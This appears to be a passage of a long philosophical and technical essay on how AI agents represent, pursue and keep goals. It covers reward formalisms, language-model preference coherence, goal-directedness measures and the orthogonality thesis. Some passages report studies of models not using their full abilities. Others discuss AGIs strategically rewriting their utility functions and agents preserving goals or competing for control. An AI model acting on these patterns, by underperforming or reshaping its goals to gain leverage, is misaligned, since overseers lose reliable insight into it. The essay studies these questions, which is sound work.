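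*On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 formalisms for specifying objectives. It treats an objective as a ranking of policies, the rules by which an agent chooses its actions. One formalism can express another if, in every environment, it can produce every ranking that the other can. The same inclusion relation holds between goal spaces in strict growth.

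Subramani and colleagues prove that each of the five formalisms in this table can express a task that the other four can't, so none of them is strictly more expressive than another.

| Formalism | What determines a policy's rank |
|---|---|
| Reward machine | Rewards that can also depend on an internal state, such as a count of visitors |
| Limit average reward | The average reward per step in the long run |
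| Linear temporal logic | The probability that a statement about the whole future is true, such as "the door eventually opens" |
| Regularised reinforcement learning | Rewards minus a penalty that depends on how the agent spreads its choices among actions |
| Nonlinear Markov reward | Some function of total reward, such as how close it is to a target |

A limit average, for example, can't express the goal of keeping one promise if nothing afterwards depends on whether the agent kept it, because a single reward makes no difference to an average over an endless future. A formula of temporal logic can express this goal, since "the agent eventually keeps the promise" is either true or false of the whole history.

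These limits apply to ways of writing objectives down, and a designer can use more than one. But they can also limit agents when the designer has to choose a formalism in advance. In reward learning, people judge a system's attempts at a task, and a program learns to predict rewards that match their judgements. Researchers have used this to train a simulated agent to do backflips. The program usually assigns a reward to one step at a time. If people want the agent to ring a bell for every seventh visitor, and the program has no record of the count, it can't learn the right reward however many judgements they provide.

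Some of the 17 formalisms can express every objective that those below them can. The most general one specifies which policies are better than others, so it can express any objective the rest can. Subramani and colleagues suspect that no current technique can optimise such objectives in general. If they are right, a designer could specify an objective but be unable to build an agent that pursues it well.

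## From representing a goal to pursuing it

In 1963, ten-year-old Andrew Wiles read about Fermat's Last Theorem in a library book and decided to prove it. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Wiles could understand the statement and knew roughly what a proof was, but he had no idea how to find one. The proof he published in 1995 relied on a good deal of mathematics that nobody had developed when he was ten.

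An agent may be able to state a goal exactly and hold it for years without being able to pursue it usefully. For example, a person may want the same thing at ten and at forty but be less able to achieve it at ten. Researchers have proved that this kind of gap between having a goal and being able to pursue it exists in reinforcement learning.

### Two buttons

Linear temporal logic can express goals such as "eventually reach the garden" and "never enter the cellar" as formulas that are true or false of an agent's whole future. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, proved that for many such goals, no algorithm is guaranteed to learn good behaviour within a fixed number of trials.

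This guarantee is called *probably approximately correct* learning. Given a tolerance ε and a failure rate δ, the algorithm must find, with probability at least 1 − δ, a policy whose chance of achieving the goal is within ε of the best possible. The number of trials it needs may depend on ε, δ and the numbers of states and actions, but not on how the environment behaves, because the agent doesn't know that in advance.

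Their simplest example amounts to a room with two buttons. Each press of one button has a probability p of opening a door to the garden, and each press of the other has the same probability of dropping the agent into a cellar it can't leave. Otherwise nothing happens. The agent knows neither p nor which button is which. It can practise for N presses, being reset to the room whenever it reaches the garden or the cellar, and must then choose a policy for eventually reaching the garden.

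1. An agent that knew the right button could keep pressing it and would be certain to reach the garden in the end, however small p was. An agent that kept pressing the wrong one would be certain to end up in the cellar.
2. If any practice press opens the door or the trapdoor, the agent knows which button is which.
3. If every practice press does nothing, the agent can only guess, and it will be wrong half the time.
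4. The probability that all N presses do nothing is (1 − p)ᴺ, which is close to 1 if p is small enough.

To keep the risk of a wrong guess down to δ, the agent needs ½(1 − p)ᴺ ≤ δ, which means

N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p).

For a 10% risk, this gives the following numbers.

| Chance that a press does something | Practice presses needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 16 |
| 1 in 100 | 161 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,609 |
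| 1 in 1,000,000 | About 1.6 million |

For any given p, some number of presses is enough, but no single number is enough for every p, and the agent doesn't know which row of the table applies. When Yang and colleagues ran existing algorithms on this example, the amount of practice needed for a 90% chance of a near-optimal policy rose steeply as p fell.

More intelligence wouldn't help, because the agent can't learn which button is which from a press that does nothing. Extra information would help, such as knowing that p is at least 1 in 100, in which case 161 presses would be enough. An agent that could read the wiring diagram wouldn't need to practise at all, but the theorem concerns agents that learn only from trials.

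The difficulty comes from the word "eventually". Suppose the goal is instead to reach the garden within 100 presses, and p is 1 in 10,000. Even the right button then works only about 1% of the time, so an agent that picks the wrong one is about one percentage point short of the best possible result. With a deadline, very rare events hardly affect how well an agent does. Yang and colleagues proved that the guarantee is available for exactly those formulas that can always be judged true or false within some fixed number of steps. These include "stay out of the cellar for 100 presses" but not "never enter the cellar".

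In *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2023), the same three researchers give a more general sufficient condition for learnability. An objective is learnable in this sense if, for any tolerance, what happens after some finite number of steps can't change the score by more than that tolerance. Ordinary discounted rewards meet this condition. If each step's reward counts for 90% as much as the previous step's, everything after the first 50 steps can contribute only about 0.5% of the maximum total. "Eventually reach the garden" doesn't meet it, because an agent that has spent a million steps in the room can still go from complete failure to complete success on the next step.

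Giving up the fixed number of trials also helps. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) proves that agents can learn the best policy for any temporal-logic goal in the limit. The method translates the goal into rewards that depend on a small memory. If a car should visit a petrol station exactly once, the memory records whether it has made no visits, one visit, or more than one, and the car earns a reward at every step while the count is one. The agent's policies approach the best one as it keeps learning, but no fixed number of trials guarantees that they are close to it.

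So an agent can work towards the garden from its first press, but without further information it has no guarantee that it will be any good at getting there by a given time.

### Trying, making progress and succeeding

The agent in the room has pressed buttons a hundred times with no effect. It has been trying the whole time but is no closer to knowing which button to press. It may still succeed by guessing.

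Wiles's life also includes most of the possible combinations of trying, making progress and succeeding. As a teenager he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem and probably got no nearer. As a graduate student he put it aside and worked on elliptic curves, which he later needed for the proof, so he was making progress on the theorem without trying to prove it. In 1993 he announced a proof with a serious gap, so he had made enormous progress but hadn't succeeded. It took him another year, with help from his former student Richard Taylor, to close the gap.

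Of these three, pursuing a goal requires only trying. It doesn't require progress, since the people who spent years trying to square the circle were pursuing a goal even though the task is impossible.

Trying to achieve a goal requires some idea of what might help, though that idea can be mistaken or very limited. When Paul Wolfskehl died in 1906, he left 100,000 marks to whoever proved Fermat's Last Theorem. Anyone rich enough could pursue a proof this way without knowing any mathematics. Someone who doesn't know how to begin can usually think of a way to find out, such as asking a teacher or going to a library.

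This makes it hard to find goals that an adult can hold but can't pursue. The clearest examples concern things that nobody can affect, such as a woman's wish that her grandfather didn't suffer before he died. There are probably more such goals for agents that can't ask, pay or study. An agent can't adjust its actions to bring about an outcome unless it represents that outcome in a way that steers its choices, so it can hold every goal it can pursue, as well as some it can't.

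### Whether language models rank outcomes consistently

A language model can write almost any sentence, so its stating a goal is poor evidence that it holds that goal. Better evidence would be choices that consistently favor some outcomes over others.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for this in 23 models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and repeatedly asked each model which of two it would prefer, swapping the order in case the model favoured whichever came first. They then fitted a statistical model in which each outcome x has an average utility μₓ and a variance σₓ². The probability of choosing x over y is

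P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If x is one unit better than y on average and each has a variance of 0.5, the language model should choose x about 84% of the time.

Larger models fitted this pattern better and were less likely to make circular choices, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of the sampled sets of three outcomes produced circular choices. Larger models also tended to value an intermediate situation by how likely it was to lead to a good result, as a planner would. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems emerge in language models as the models grow.

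A utility function that fits one set of choices may not predict choices involving new options. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested this by improving the options. If a model prefers A to B, it should normally also prefer a better version of A to B. They took 100 of Mazeika and colleagues' outcomes and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. One series might run from a country that bans all foreign travel to one that lets everybody travel freely. They had models compare every version with 30 unrelated outcomes, 20 times each, and counted the pairings of a series with an outcome in which a model's preference for the series never fell as the versions got better.

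When the models compared two versions from the same series, they chose the better one 97% of the time. But when they compared those versions with unrelated outcomes, only 59.5% of the series passed on average, and the best configuration reached 80.1%. Larger models didn't reliably do better, as the results for three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 show.

| | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
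| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

This test is so strict that a series fails if a model chooses one version 50% of the time and the next, better version 48%. Ajayi and colleagues report that a steadily rising curve fits the choices well on average (R² = 0.93), so most of the failures must be fairly small departures from the right order. They also point out that companies often train small models to imitate larger ones, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of size. Their results count against the claim that coherence simply increases with scale, but not against the more modest claim that models' choices between outcomes show considerable order.

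### Whether they work for what they prefer

An agent can rank outcomes consistently without pursuing the ones it ranks highest. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, worked out how seven language models ranked outcomes, and found that the rankings predicted 94.4% of further choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and to translate from Chinese. In the prompt, they described the task as a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won, sometimes one the model had ranked high and sometimes one it had ranked low. Other language models then judged pairs of entries without knowing what had been promised.

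| Comparison | How often judges preferred the first |
|---|---|
| Highly ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Instruction to make a strong effort against no such instruction | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class essayist" against "You are a skilled essayist" | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% |

The 51.2% is indistinguishable from chance, even though the models did better work when told to try harder and the judges could tell good work from bad.

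The result has other possible explanations. A model might not treat the sponsor's promise as real, or training may have taught it to work equally well for everybody even if it has preferences, as a conscientious translator does. The harmful outcomes show that a promised consequence can affect quality, at least when developers train models to avoid that consequence. All seven models were also less capable than the best systems available at the time, so the experiment provides little evidence about the most capable models.

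By contrast, the newer *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that how long models persist at a task that earns a donation depends on who will receive the money. Persistence is closer to pursuit than the quality of a single essay is, because an agent that wants an outcome should be slower to give up on it. So the outcome at stake can affect a model's behavior in one setting and make no detectable difference in another.

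### Ability that goes unused

A model may fail at a task because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't use the ability it has. MEG, the measure of goal-directedness based on predicting behaviour, gives a low score in both cases. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Tom Everitt and colleagues (2025) tried to tell these cases apart. They gave models tasks that involved gathering information, thinking hard and carrying out a plan. They used simpler subtasks to estimate how well each model could do if it applied all its relevant abilities.

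Suppose a model has to build a tall tower from blocks whose heights it must first measure. Random building would produce a tower of 50 cm, and the model's performance on measuring and stacking separately suggests that it could reach 90 cm. If its tower is 70 cm tall, it has achieved half the possible improvement over random building. A weaker model that could reach only 60 cm, and does, builds a shorter tower but makes full use of its abilities.

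Everitt and colleagues found that most of the models they tested, from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, were not fully goal-directed in this sense. A model's goal-directedness was fairly consistent across tasks and differed from its overall performance. Prompts meant to motivate the model had only a moderate effect. The method depends on identifying every ability a task needs. For example, a model might measure and stack well but be bad at remembering the measurements while it stacks, and researchers using the test would then mistake its weak memory for a lack of effort.

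Alexander Hägele and colleagues (2026) looked at failures in a different way in *The Hot Mess of AI*. A system that reliably pursues the wrong goal should make the same kind of mistake each time, whereas a "hot mess" should make different mistakes. They ran models repeatedly on the same problems and divided the error into bias, which is the consistent part, and variance, which changes from run to run:

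incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance).

The longer models spent reasoning and acting, the more incoherent their failures were. Larger models tended to be more coherent than smaller ones on easy tasks, but less coherent in several settings with harder tasks. Hägele and colleagues also trained networks of different sizes to imitate a procedure that steps towards the minimum of a function. As the networks grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, meaning that they improved faster at aiming for the minimum than at reaching it reliably.

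Incoherence is the fraction of a system's error that comes from variance, so it can rise even when bias and variance both fall. If a small model has a squared bias of 8 and a variance of 2, its incoherence is 20%. A larger model with a squared bias of 1 and a variance of 1 has an incoherence of 50%, although its total error is only a fifth as large. Varied failures are also compatible with having a goal. A mathematician who can't prove a theorem will probably fail in a different way each month because she keeps trying new approaches. If she always failed in the same way, she would seem less serious about proving it. The results do suggest that an agent's hold on a goal can weaken over a long task, so it may be able to pursue a goal for ten steps but not for a thousand.

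### Tasks that take people hours

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures how long a task a system can complete. It times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and records which ones each system completes. It then fits a curve for the probability of success, which falls as tasks get longer:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ),

where t is how long the task takes a person and b is how steeply success declines. The *time horizon* h is the length at which the system succeeds half the time. If h is 12 hours and b is 1, the system succeeds at 80% of the tasks that take a person three hours.

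The time horizon was about 3.5 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023. The latest point estimate within the range METR considers reliable is about 12 hours, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. For the more recent Claude Mythos Preview, METR gives only a lower bound of 16 hours. METR says in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that its current tasks can't reliably measure anything longer.

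A 12-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks would take a person, and the system may finish them in minutes. It doesn't show that the system cares about what happens 12 hours from now, so it doesn't measure Levin's cognitive light cone. A long horizon is good evidence that a system can pursue a wide range of goals if somebody assigns them. But because METR chooses the tasks and tells the system what to do, it is almost no evidence about which goals, if any, the system would have for their own sake.

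### Levels of goal complexity

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) suggest in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* that more capable agents "can form or pursue more complex goals". They propose six levels and rate four systems.

| Level | What the agent can do | Systems at this level |
|---|---|---|
| GC.0 | Has no goal | |
| GC.1 | Pursues a single goal fairly directly | |
| GC.2 | Pursues a single goal through a more complex sequence of actions | AlphaGo |
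| GC.3 | Breaks a complex goal into subgoals and pursues them fairly directly | ChatGPT-3.5 |
| GC.4 | Balances and orders many subgoals, which may themselves be difficult | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools, Waymo's self-driving car |
| GC.5 | Does all of this, generates its own goals without limit and interprets vague ones | |

They illustrate the idea by comparing turning off a light switch with finding a life partner or choosing an interest rate for a country. They also liken a complex goal to a large maze with many junctions. But adding junctions to a maze only makes the exit harder to reach, and an agent trying to get there still has the same goal.

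One way to test whether the levels measure goals or difficulty is to look for goals that are simple but hard to achieve, or complex but easy. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel mention several possible measures of complexity, including the length of the shortest description of a goal and the computing resources needed to achieve it. These two measures can rank goals in opposite orders. Fermat's Last Theorem takes one line to state, but mathematicians took more than 350 years to prove it. Setting a thousand light switches to a particular random pattern takes a thousand bits to describe, but anyone with a list of the settings can do it in a few minutes.

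The levels mostly follow neither measure. They describe how an agent organises its pursuit of a goal, especially whether it divides the goal into parts, so they aren't simply a ranking by difficulty. AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the world's best Go players, is only at GC.2 because it has the single goal of winning. ChatGPT-3.5 is a level higher, although it would lose badly to AlphaGo at Go and few of the requests it could handle were as difficult as beating a champion.

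How an agent breaks a goal into subgoals depends on the agent and its surroundings as well as on the goal. A chess beginner told to win may break the task into protecting the king and capturing pieces, while a program with the same goal may just search for the move with the best chance of winning. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest using the length of a plan as a proxy for the complexity of a goal, and they cite METR's work on task lengths. But a plan can get longer without any change in the agent's goal.

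The steps from GC.1 to GC.4 are evidence about which goals an agent can pursue. An agent at GC.1 can turn off a light if the switch is in front of it. If the switch is in a locked room, and the agent has to find out who has the key and persuade her to lend it, it will need the abilities of GC.3 or GC.4, but its goal is still to have the light off. GC.5 is different, because an agent that can generate new goals may come to hold ones that it couldn't hold before.

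## Whether a more capable agent can keep every simpler goal

An agent that gains new goals may also lose old ones. A woman who badly wanted a pony at ten may not want one at forty. This doesn't count against the retention claim, because she could still take up riding. A counterexample has to be a goal that a less capable agent could have but a more capable agent couldn't, because of its greater capability.

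### Giving a better planner an old goal

People can represent many of the goals of simpler agents. Anyone who has read about the digger wasp knows roughly what her goal is, which is to have the cricket at the entrance before she goes in. To hold that goal, a person would also have to let it guide their actions.

Armstrong points out that giving an agent a new goal is trivial if its utility function is separate from its planning, because a designer can replace the function and leave the planner alone. Humans and neural networks have no such division, so for them he suggests a method based on coercion. A person with a gun to her head will carefully fill in forms, walk dogs or push buttons in any order the gunman likes. Armstrong proposes building both roles into a single system, in which one part does the planning and the other checks whether a goal is being met and punishes the planner if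 it isn't. The checker doesn't need to be intelligent, as long as it can tell whether the goal is being met. If the planner were anything like a human, he thinks, it would soon adopt the goal as its own, and the checker would become unnecessary.

A good general argument that a more capable agent can keep a simpler agent's goals is that the simpler agent already contains something like a mechanism for checking whether those goals are met. If a dog wants its ball, some part of the dog registers whether it has the ball. If that part were connected to a better memory and a better planner, the resulting agent should be more capable than the dog and still want what the dog wants. Nobody knows how to do this to a real dog, but it is hard to see why it would be impossible.

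In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) objects to separating intelligence from values. He thinks a complete utility function is impossible to specify, because realistic decisions involve too many interacting variables for any physical computer to evaluate every combination. Animals manage because evolution has given them shortcuts, such as a bitter taste that makes them spit out a poisonous berry. On his view, an intelligence without values of this kind could not tell what was relevant. This is less of a problem for a planner with a dog's checker than for a perfect planner with an arbitrary utility function, because the dog's checker relies on the dog's shortcuts and never evaluated every combination.

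### Representing, holding and keeping

A more capable agent might be able to represent a simpler agent's goal, to hold it at a given moment, or to keep it while learning and reflecting. An agent can do the first without the second, or the second without the third. A historian can represent an Aztec priest's goal of feeding the sun with blood without sharing it. A man can take up the goal of learning the cello and drop it after a weekend.

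The retention claim requires only that a more capable agent can hold each simpler goal. But capable agents tend to learn and reflect a lot, so if doing so always made them lose a certain goal soon after acquiring it, few would have that goal at any given time.

There is a standard argument that more capable agents would keep their goals. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, imagines a superintelligent AI that wants as many paperclips as possible and considers whether to switch to the goal of preserving ecosystems. The AI hasn't changed its goal yet, so it compares the two goals by how many paperclips each would lead to. Keeping the paperclip goal will usually lead to more paperclips, so the AI will usually keep it.

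The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine couldn't see that ecosystems are worth more. Häggström answered that if it did switch for that reason, its goal had never been to maximise paperclips, but must have been something like "maximise paperclips until you find a worthier goal". This reply protects the argument by making it true by definition. If every agent that abandons a final goal on reflection must have had a longer goal with an "until" in it, then reflection can never change a final goal, and we learn nothing about what agents will actually do. Häggström thinks that people change their goals so easily because they have no clear idea what their final goals are, if they have any.

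### Goals about one's own abilities

An intelligent agent that wanted to be stupid, and could modify its own mind, would soon make itself stupid. Armstrong adds that it is hard to see how an agent with this goal could have become intelligent. He also mentions an indirect version, in which the agent wants to impress people who want it to be an idiot.

The agent's intelligence never prevents it from holding the goal, though. An agent that could not alter itself could go on wanting to be stupid for centuries. So the example counts only against the claim that agents can keep every goal, and only because the agent stops being capable rather than because it loses the goal.

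Bostrom points out that an agent can also want to be ignorant of particular facts. A man may not want to know whether he has inherited the disease that killed his father. If he is good at drawing conclusions, he may work it out from a cousin's symptoms without meaning to. He can hold the goal as well as anybody, but his ability makes it harder to achieve.

Wanting to find something out is a more serious counterexample. A ten-year-old can want to find out whether 91 is a prime number. Someone who sees at a glance that it is 7 × 13 can't want this, even for a moment, because she already knows. To share the child's goal, she would have to forget something or become worse at arithmetic. One could reply that the child's real goal is to *know* whether 91 is prime, which the adult can share and has already achieved, but a child who enjoys puzzles may care more about working out the answer than about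 having it.

Armstrong's own, more technical example is an agent that wants to prove the Gödel statement of the more intelligent being it could become. Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent set of rules strong enough for basic arithmetic leaves some true statement unproved. If an agent reasons by such rules, this is its Gödel statement. Once the agent becomes the more intelligent being, it can't keep both the original statement and the original description as its goal. If it still aims at the same statement, it is trying to prove its own Gödel statement, which it can't do. If it aims at whatever now fits the description, its goal has become a different statement, the Gödel statement of a still more intelligent being.

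A defender of the retention claim can exclude goals like these, as Armstrong does in his version of the orthogonality thesis, but the claim then no longer covers every goal.

### Goals an agent gives up on purpose

Some agents would have good reason to change their own final goals, for example to save memory. Suppose one clause of an agent's utility function takes up memory that the agent could use to gain 1 unit of what it wants. If the clause has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ever affecting a decision, and would then be worth 500 units, keeping it is worth only 0.5 units on average, so the agent should delete it. The agent is still able to hold the goal, but it has a reason not to keep it. An agent with more memory should have less reason to discard old goals.

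Other agents can provide a stronger reason for an agent to change its goals. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with roughly the full range of human mental abilities, that promises to reward a woman called Alice if she is nice to it. Once she has been nice, the AGI gains nothing by rewarding her. Alice can predict this, so she isn't nice. But if the AGI visibly rewrites its utility function so that it hates breaking promises, she can trust it, and the AGI does better even by the standard of its old goal.

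According to Miller and colleagues, this usually makes sense only if the AGI expects the change to serve its old goal, cares how others treat it, and can let them see at least part of its utility function. How far it will go depends on its surroundings:

- If it is by far the most powerful agent around, it has no reason to change.
- If a few other agents are powerful enough to matter, it will probably make some changes, and which ones it makes will depend on how intelligent it is.
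- If it has many equals, and falling slightly behind them is fatal, it will give up almost everything it originally wanted.

In the last case, suppose each agent devotes a share *p* of its utility function to being a good ally, and agents with a higher *p* get more resources. Any agent that barely has enough resources to survive has to match its rivals, so the agents keep raising *p* little by little until it is close to 1 and little remains of their original goals. They could avoid this by agreeing to limit *p*, but each would be tempted to exceed the limit.

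A series of changes can even reverse an agent's goal when each change looks like an improvement at the time. Miller and colleagues imagine an AGI that loves paperclips and another that loves thumbtacks. To form an alliance they can both trust, each changes its goals to care equally about paperclips and thumbtacks. A powerful third AGI that loves thumbtacks and detests paperclips then threatens war unless they adopt its goals. By the standard they now share, the extra thumbtacks are worth more than all the paperclips, so they agree. In two steps, the first AGI has gone from loving paperclips to hating them. It could have protected itself by committing in advance to refuse any later change that was worse by its original standard, but an ally would have trusted it less.

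These cases show that an agent can hold a goal and still be unable to keep it in certain environments. Miller and colleagues accept that for more or less any goal and any level of intelligence, there is some environment in which an agent can have both, which is enough for the retention claim.

### Goals that rest on a mistake

A more capable agent may be less able to hold a goal that depends on a false belief. For example, a child who believes the moon is made of green cheese may want to bring some home. Häggström argues that a more intelligent agent can consider whether the moon is made of cheese as easily as anyone else, but is less likely to conclude that it is, because part of being intelligent is not accepting false propositions.

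In *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, Tegmark (2014) imagines an AI told to maximise the number of people whose souls go to heaven. It starts by making people more compassionate and getting them to attend church. Then it reaches a complete scientific understanding of human beings and discovers that souls don't exist. Tegmark asks, "Now what?" The Alignment Forum's entry on *ontological crisis* compares this sort of discovery to a believer's loss of faith, after which some of the person's old goals may no longer make sense.

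The AI can still represent its goal, but whether it still holds that goal depends on how sure it is that souls don't exist. Suppose it thinks there is a one in a billion chance that they do, and that one plan would then send 1,000 more of them to heaven than another. On average, the first plan is better by 0.000001 souls. The AI will choose that plan despite the tiny difference, because it cares about nothing else and the two plans are equally good if there are no souls. Its goal will therefore determine its choices as much as before. A former believer behaves differently because he has other goals, such as a quiet Sunday morning, which easily outweigh such a small chance.

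The AI would lose its goal only if it became completely certain that there are no souls, or if it found that "soul" had no definite meaning, so that it couldn't tell what would count as saving one. Tegmark suspects that goals such as maximising the meaningfulness of human life might also be undefined.

Capability isn't the same as knowledge. Isaac Newton was among the most capable people who have lived, yet he spent years on alchemy, trying among other things to make the philosopher's stone. He could hold that goal because nobody in his time had the evidence that would have ruled it out. A very capable agent can therefore hold a goal that rests on a false belief, but it may not keep the goal once it learns the belief is false.

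### When the world turns out to be made of something else

An agent's *ontology* is the kinds of things and properties it uses to describe the world. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, considers an agent that knows only classical physics and aims to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If it then adopts quantum physics, its new description of the world may not mention atoms, and the agent has to work out what its goal now means. De Blanc calls this an *ontological crisis*.

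He suggests translating each state in the new ontology back into the old one and scoring it there. The translation can be uncertain. If φ(s | s′) is the probability that the new state s′ corresponds to the old state s, and U is the old utility function, then the new one is

U′(s′) = Σₛ φ(s | s′) · U(s).

The projections that erase promises work in the same way, except that each detailed state corresponds to exactly one simpler state.

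De Blanc chooses the translation φ that makes the two ontologies agree as closely as possible. The agent translates a state from the new ontology into the old one, predicts there what an action will do, and translates the result back into the new one. The result should be close to what the agent would predict directly in the new ontology. The same should hold when starting from the old ontology, and both ontologies should predict similar observations.

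He tested this on an agent that thinks it is in a corridor with four places and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five places. A simple search program, run ten times from random starting points, produced the translation in the first two columns of this table. The last column applies that translation to a different goal, which de Blanc doesn't discuss.

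| Place in the new corridor | Corresponding place in the old one | Score for "stand at the right end" | Score for "stand in the second place" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The goal of standing at the right end stays exactly the same. The goal of standing in the second place changes slightly, because the agent used to value only one place and now gives half credit for the middle of the corridor. De Blanc calls his method ad hoc. It works only for ontologies with a finite number of states, and the calculations become impractical when there are many.

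AIXI avoids the crisis by caring only about its own sensory data, which it never has to redescribe. An agent whose beliefs and goals both use a fixed ontology would also avoid it, because it would never abandon that ontology. It would either get more and more confused or learn to model quantum effects in classical terms, and its utility function would still apply in both cases.

Physicists found a definition of temperature that works in quantum physics, and thermostats remained useful. They had good reason to expect such a definition, since the new theory didn't change how warm rooms were. There may not be one for "soul".

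### Whether translation is good enough

Jessica Taylor, who writes about AI and philosophy, doubts that translation solves the problem. Her *obliqueness thesis* is that greater intelligence tends to change an agent's values without making all agents' values converge. She argues that agents don't divide neatly into beliefs that improve with intelligence and goals that stay fixed. One reason she gives is that more intelligent agents tend to adopt more realistic ontologies. Agents most naturally state goals in terms of the ontology they have, so their intelligence and goals will tend to be related. She thinks that forcing old values into a new ontology involves unnatural "warps". She finds the existing methods of translation, including de Blanc's, unsatisfying, but says a satisfactory one would change her mind.

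Taylor remarks that paperclips seem most relevant to agents of about human intelligence. An insect has no concept of a paperclip, and for an agent that thinks in terms of quantum fields, "paperclip" may be a clumsy way to group things. If so, the goal of making paperclips has an upper threshold of intelligence as well as a lower one, although an agent above the upper threshold could still hold the goal but would find it awkward.

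This is a problem for the strong form of the orthogonality thesis in Arbital, which says that pursuing a goal involves no difficulty beyond working out how to reach it. It is less of a problem for the claim that a more capable agent can keep simpler goals. Quantum physicists still buy paperclips, and their knowledge of physics doesn't seem to get in the way. A more capable agent can keep using a crude concept alongside its better ones, as long as it remembers how to apply it.

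A simpler goal can be hard to keep when a more capable agent faces cases the old concept never covered. A human who wants paperclips has probably never considered whether a bent wire a thousandth of a millimetre long, with no paper small enough for it to hold, would count as one. A very capable agent that could make trillions of these wires would have to decide. Two such agents could decide differently and both claim to have kept the old goal, so it is hard to say which of them, if either, still has exactly the goal it started with.

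### Pressure towards simpler goals

Another worry is that capable agents would simplify their goals. People who understand a subject well can usually describe it more briefly, so more intelligent agents may have more compressed representations. An agent also has to represent its goals, and if it compresses those too, they may get simpler. A child might start with separate wishes to share her toys, write thank-you letters and not hit her brother, and later replace them all with the wish to be kind. If kindness then turned out not to require thank-you letters, she would stop wanting to write them. At the extreme, a superintelligent agent might end up with a goal as simple as filling the universe with copies of one tiny pattern.

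One reply is that capable agents compress their descriptions of the world but also represent many more things. A mathematician understands calculus more compactly than a beginner does, but a mouse has no understanding of calculus to compress. The mathematician's goals, such as proving a theorem that few people can read, are hardly simpler than the mouse's. A weaker reply is that compressing a description of the world doesn't shrink the goal, which the agent only has to restate in new terms. That assumes a cleaner line between beliefs and goals than people seem to have, since wanting something is often very close to believing that it would be good. Compression may explain why some goals change as an agent learns, but it doesn't imply that the agent can no longer hold the original ones.

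*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay from April 2026, accepts Taylor's argument and adds competition between agents. It grants that a highly intelligent agent devoted to paperclips is possible. But such an agent would have to keep translating between fundamental physics and paperclips, and resist changes to itself that would make it more adaptable, while its rivals pursued general ability directly. The essay therefore predicts that agents that value intelligence for its own sake will win.

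Its evidence comes mainly from human beings, whose inherited urge to explore the next valley has led them to map the oldest light in the universe. Tegmark similarly notes that people use contraceptives despite having worked out that evolution shaped them to pass on their genes. But most people never wanted to pass on their genes as such, so this isn't a case of an agent losing its own goal. The urge to explore is a better example, although people who study ancient light can still enjoy exploring nearby places.

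The obvious objection is that an agent devoted to paperclips can pursue intelligence as a means, and so do everything its rivals do. The essay accepts this, but doubts that such an agent would be as stable over a long competition. It treats as most important the objection that one agent might defeat all the others early on and then face no competition. It answers that keeping power forever would still take a great deal of intelligence. That is probably true, but an agent that wanted paperclips would have every reason to become that intelligent. A reader also objected that ants do extremely well by being suited to their surroundings, without being very intelligent, and the author replied that ants aren't competing to control the universe.

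Nobody has measured how much an agent would lose by keeping a translation of "paperclip", but the loss looks small for an agent that has mastered physics. According to the essay, its view would be weakened if increasingly capable AI models kept their literal training targets through large changes in how they describe the world. For now this is an argument about which goals will be common, and the others remain possible even on the essay's view.

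### Abilities that do not line up

Cannon suggests that human intelligence, though generally more complex, may be anatomically incapable of some of the goals that suit a butterfly. A female butterfly drums on a leaf with her feet to taste whether it comes from a plant her caterpillars can eat. A botanist can also want the eggs to be on the right plant, and can identify that plant better than the butterfly can. But if the butterfly's goal is to have a certain taste under her feet, no human can pick out that taste. A chemist could identify the compounds that cause it and look for leaves that contain them. Whether the chemist would then have the butterfly's goal depends on how finely we distinguish between goals.

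An agent with human intelligence and a butterfly's feet, connected to its brain in the right way, could presumably want the taste itself. So Cannon's example casts doubt on the claim that every human can hold the butterfly's goals, but not on the claim that some agent at least as capable as a human can hold them.

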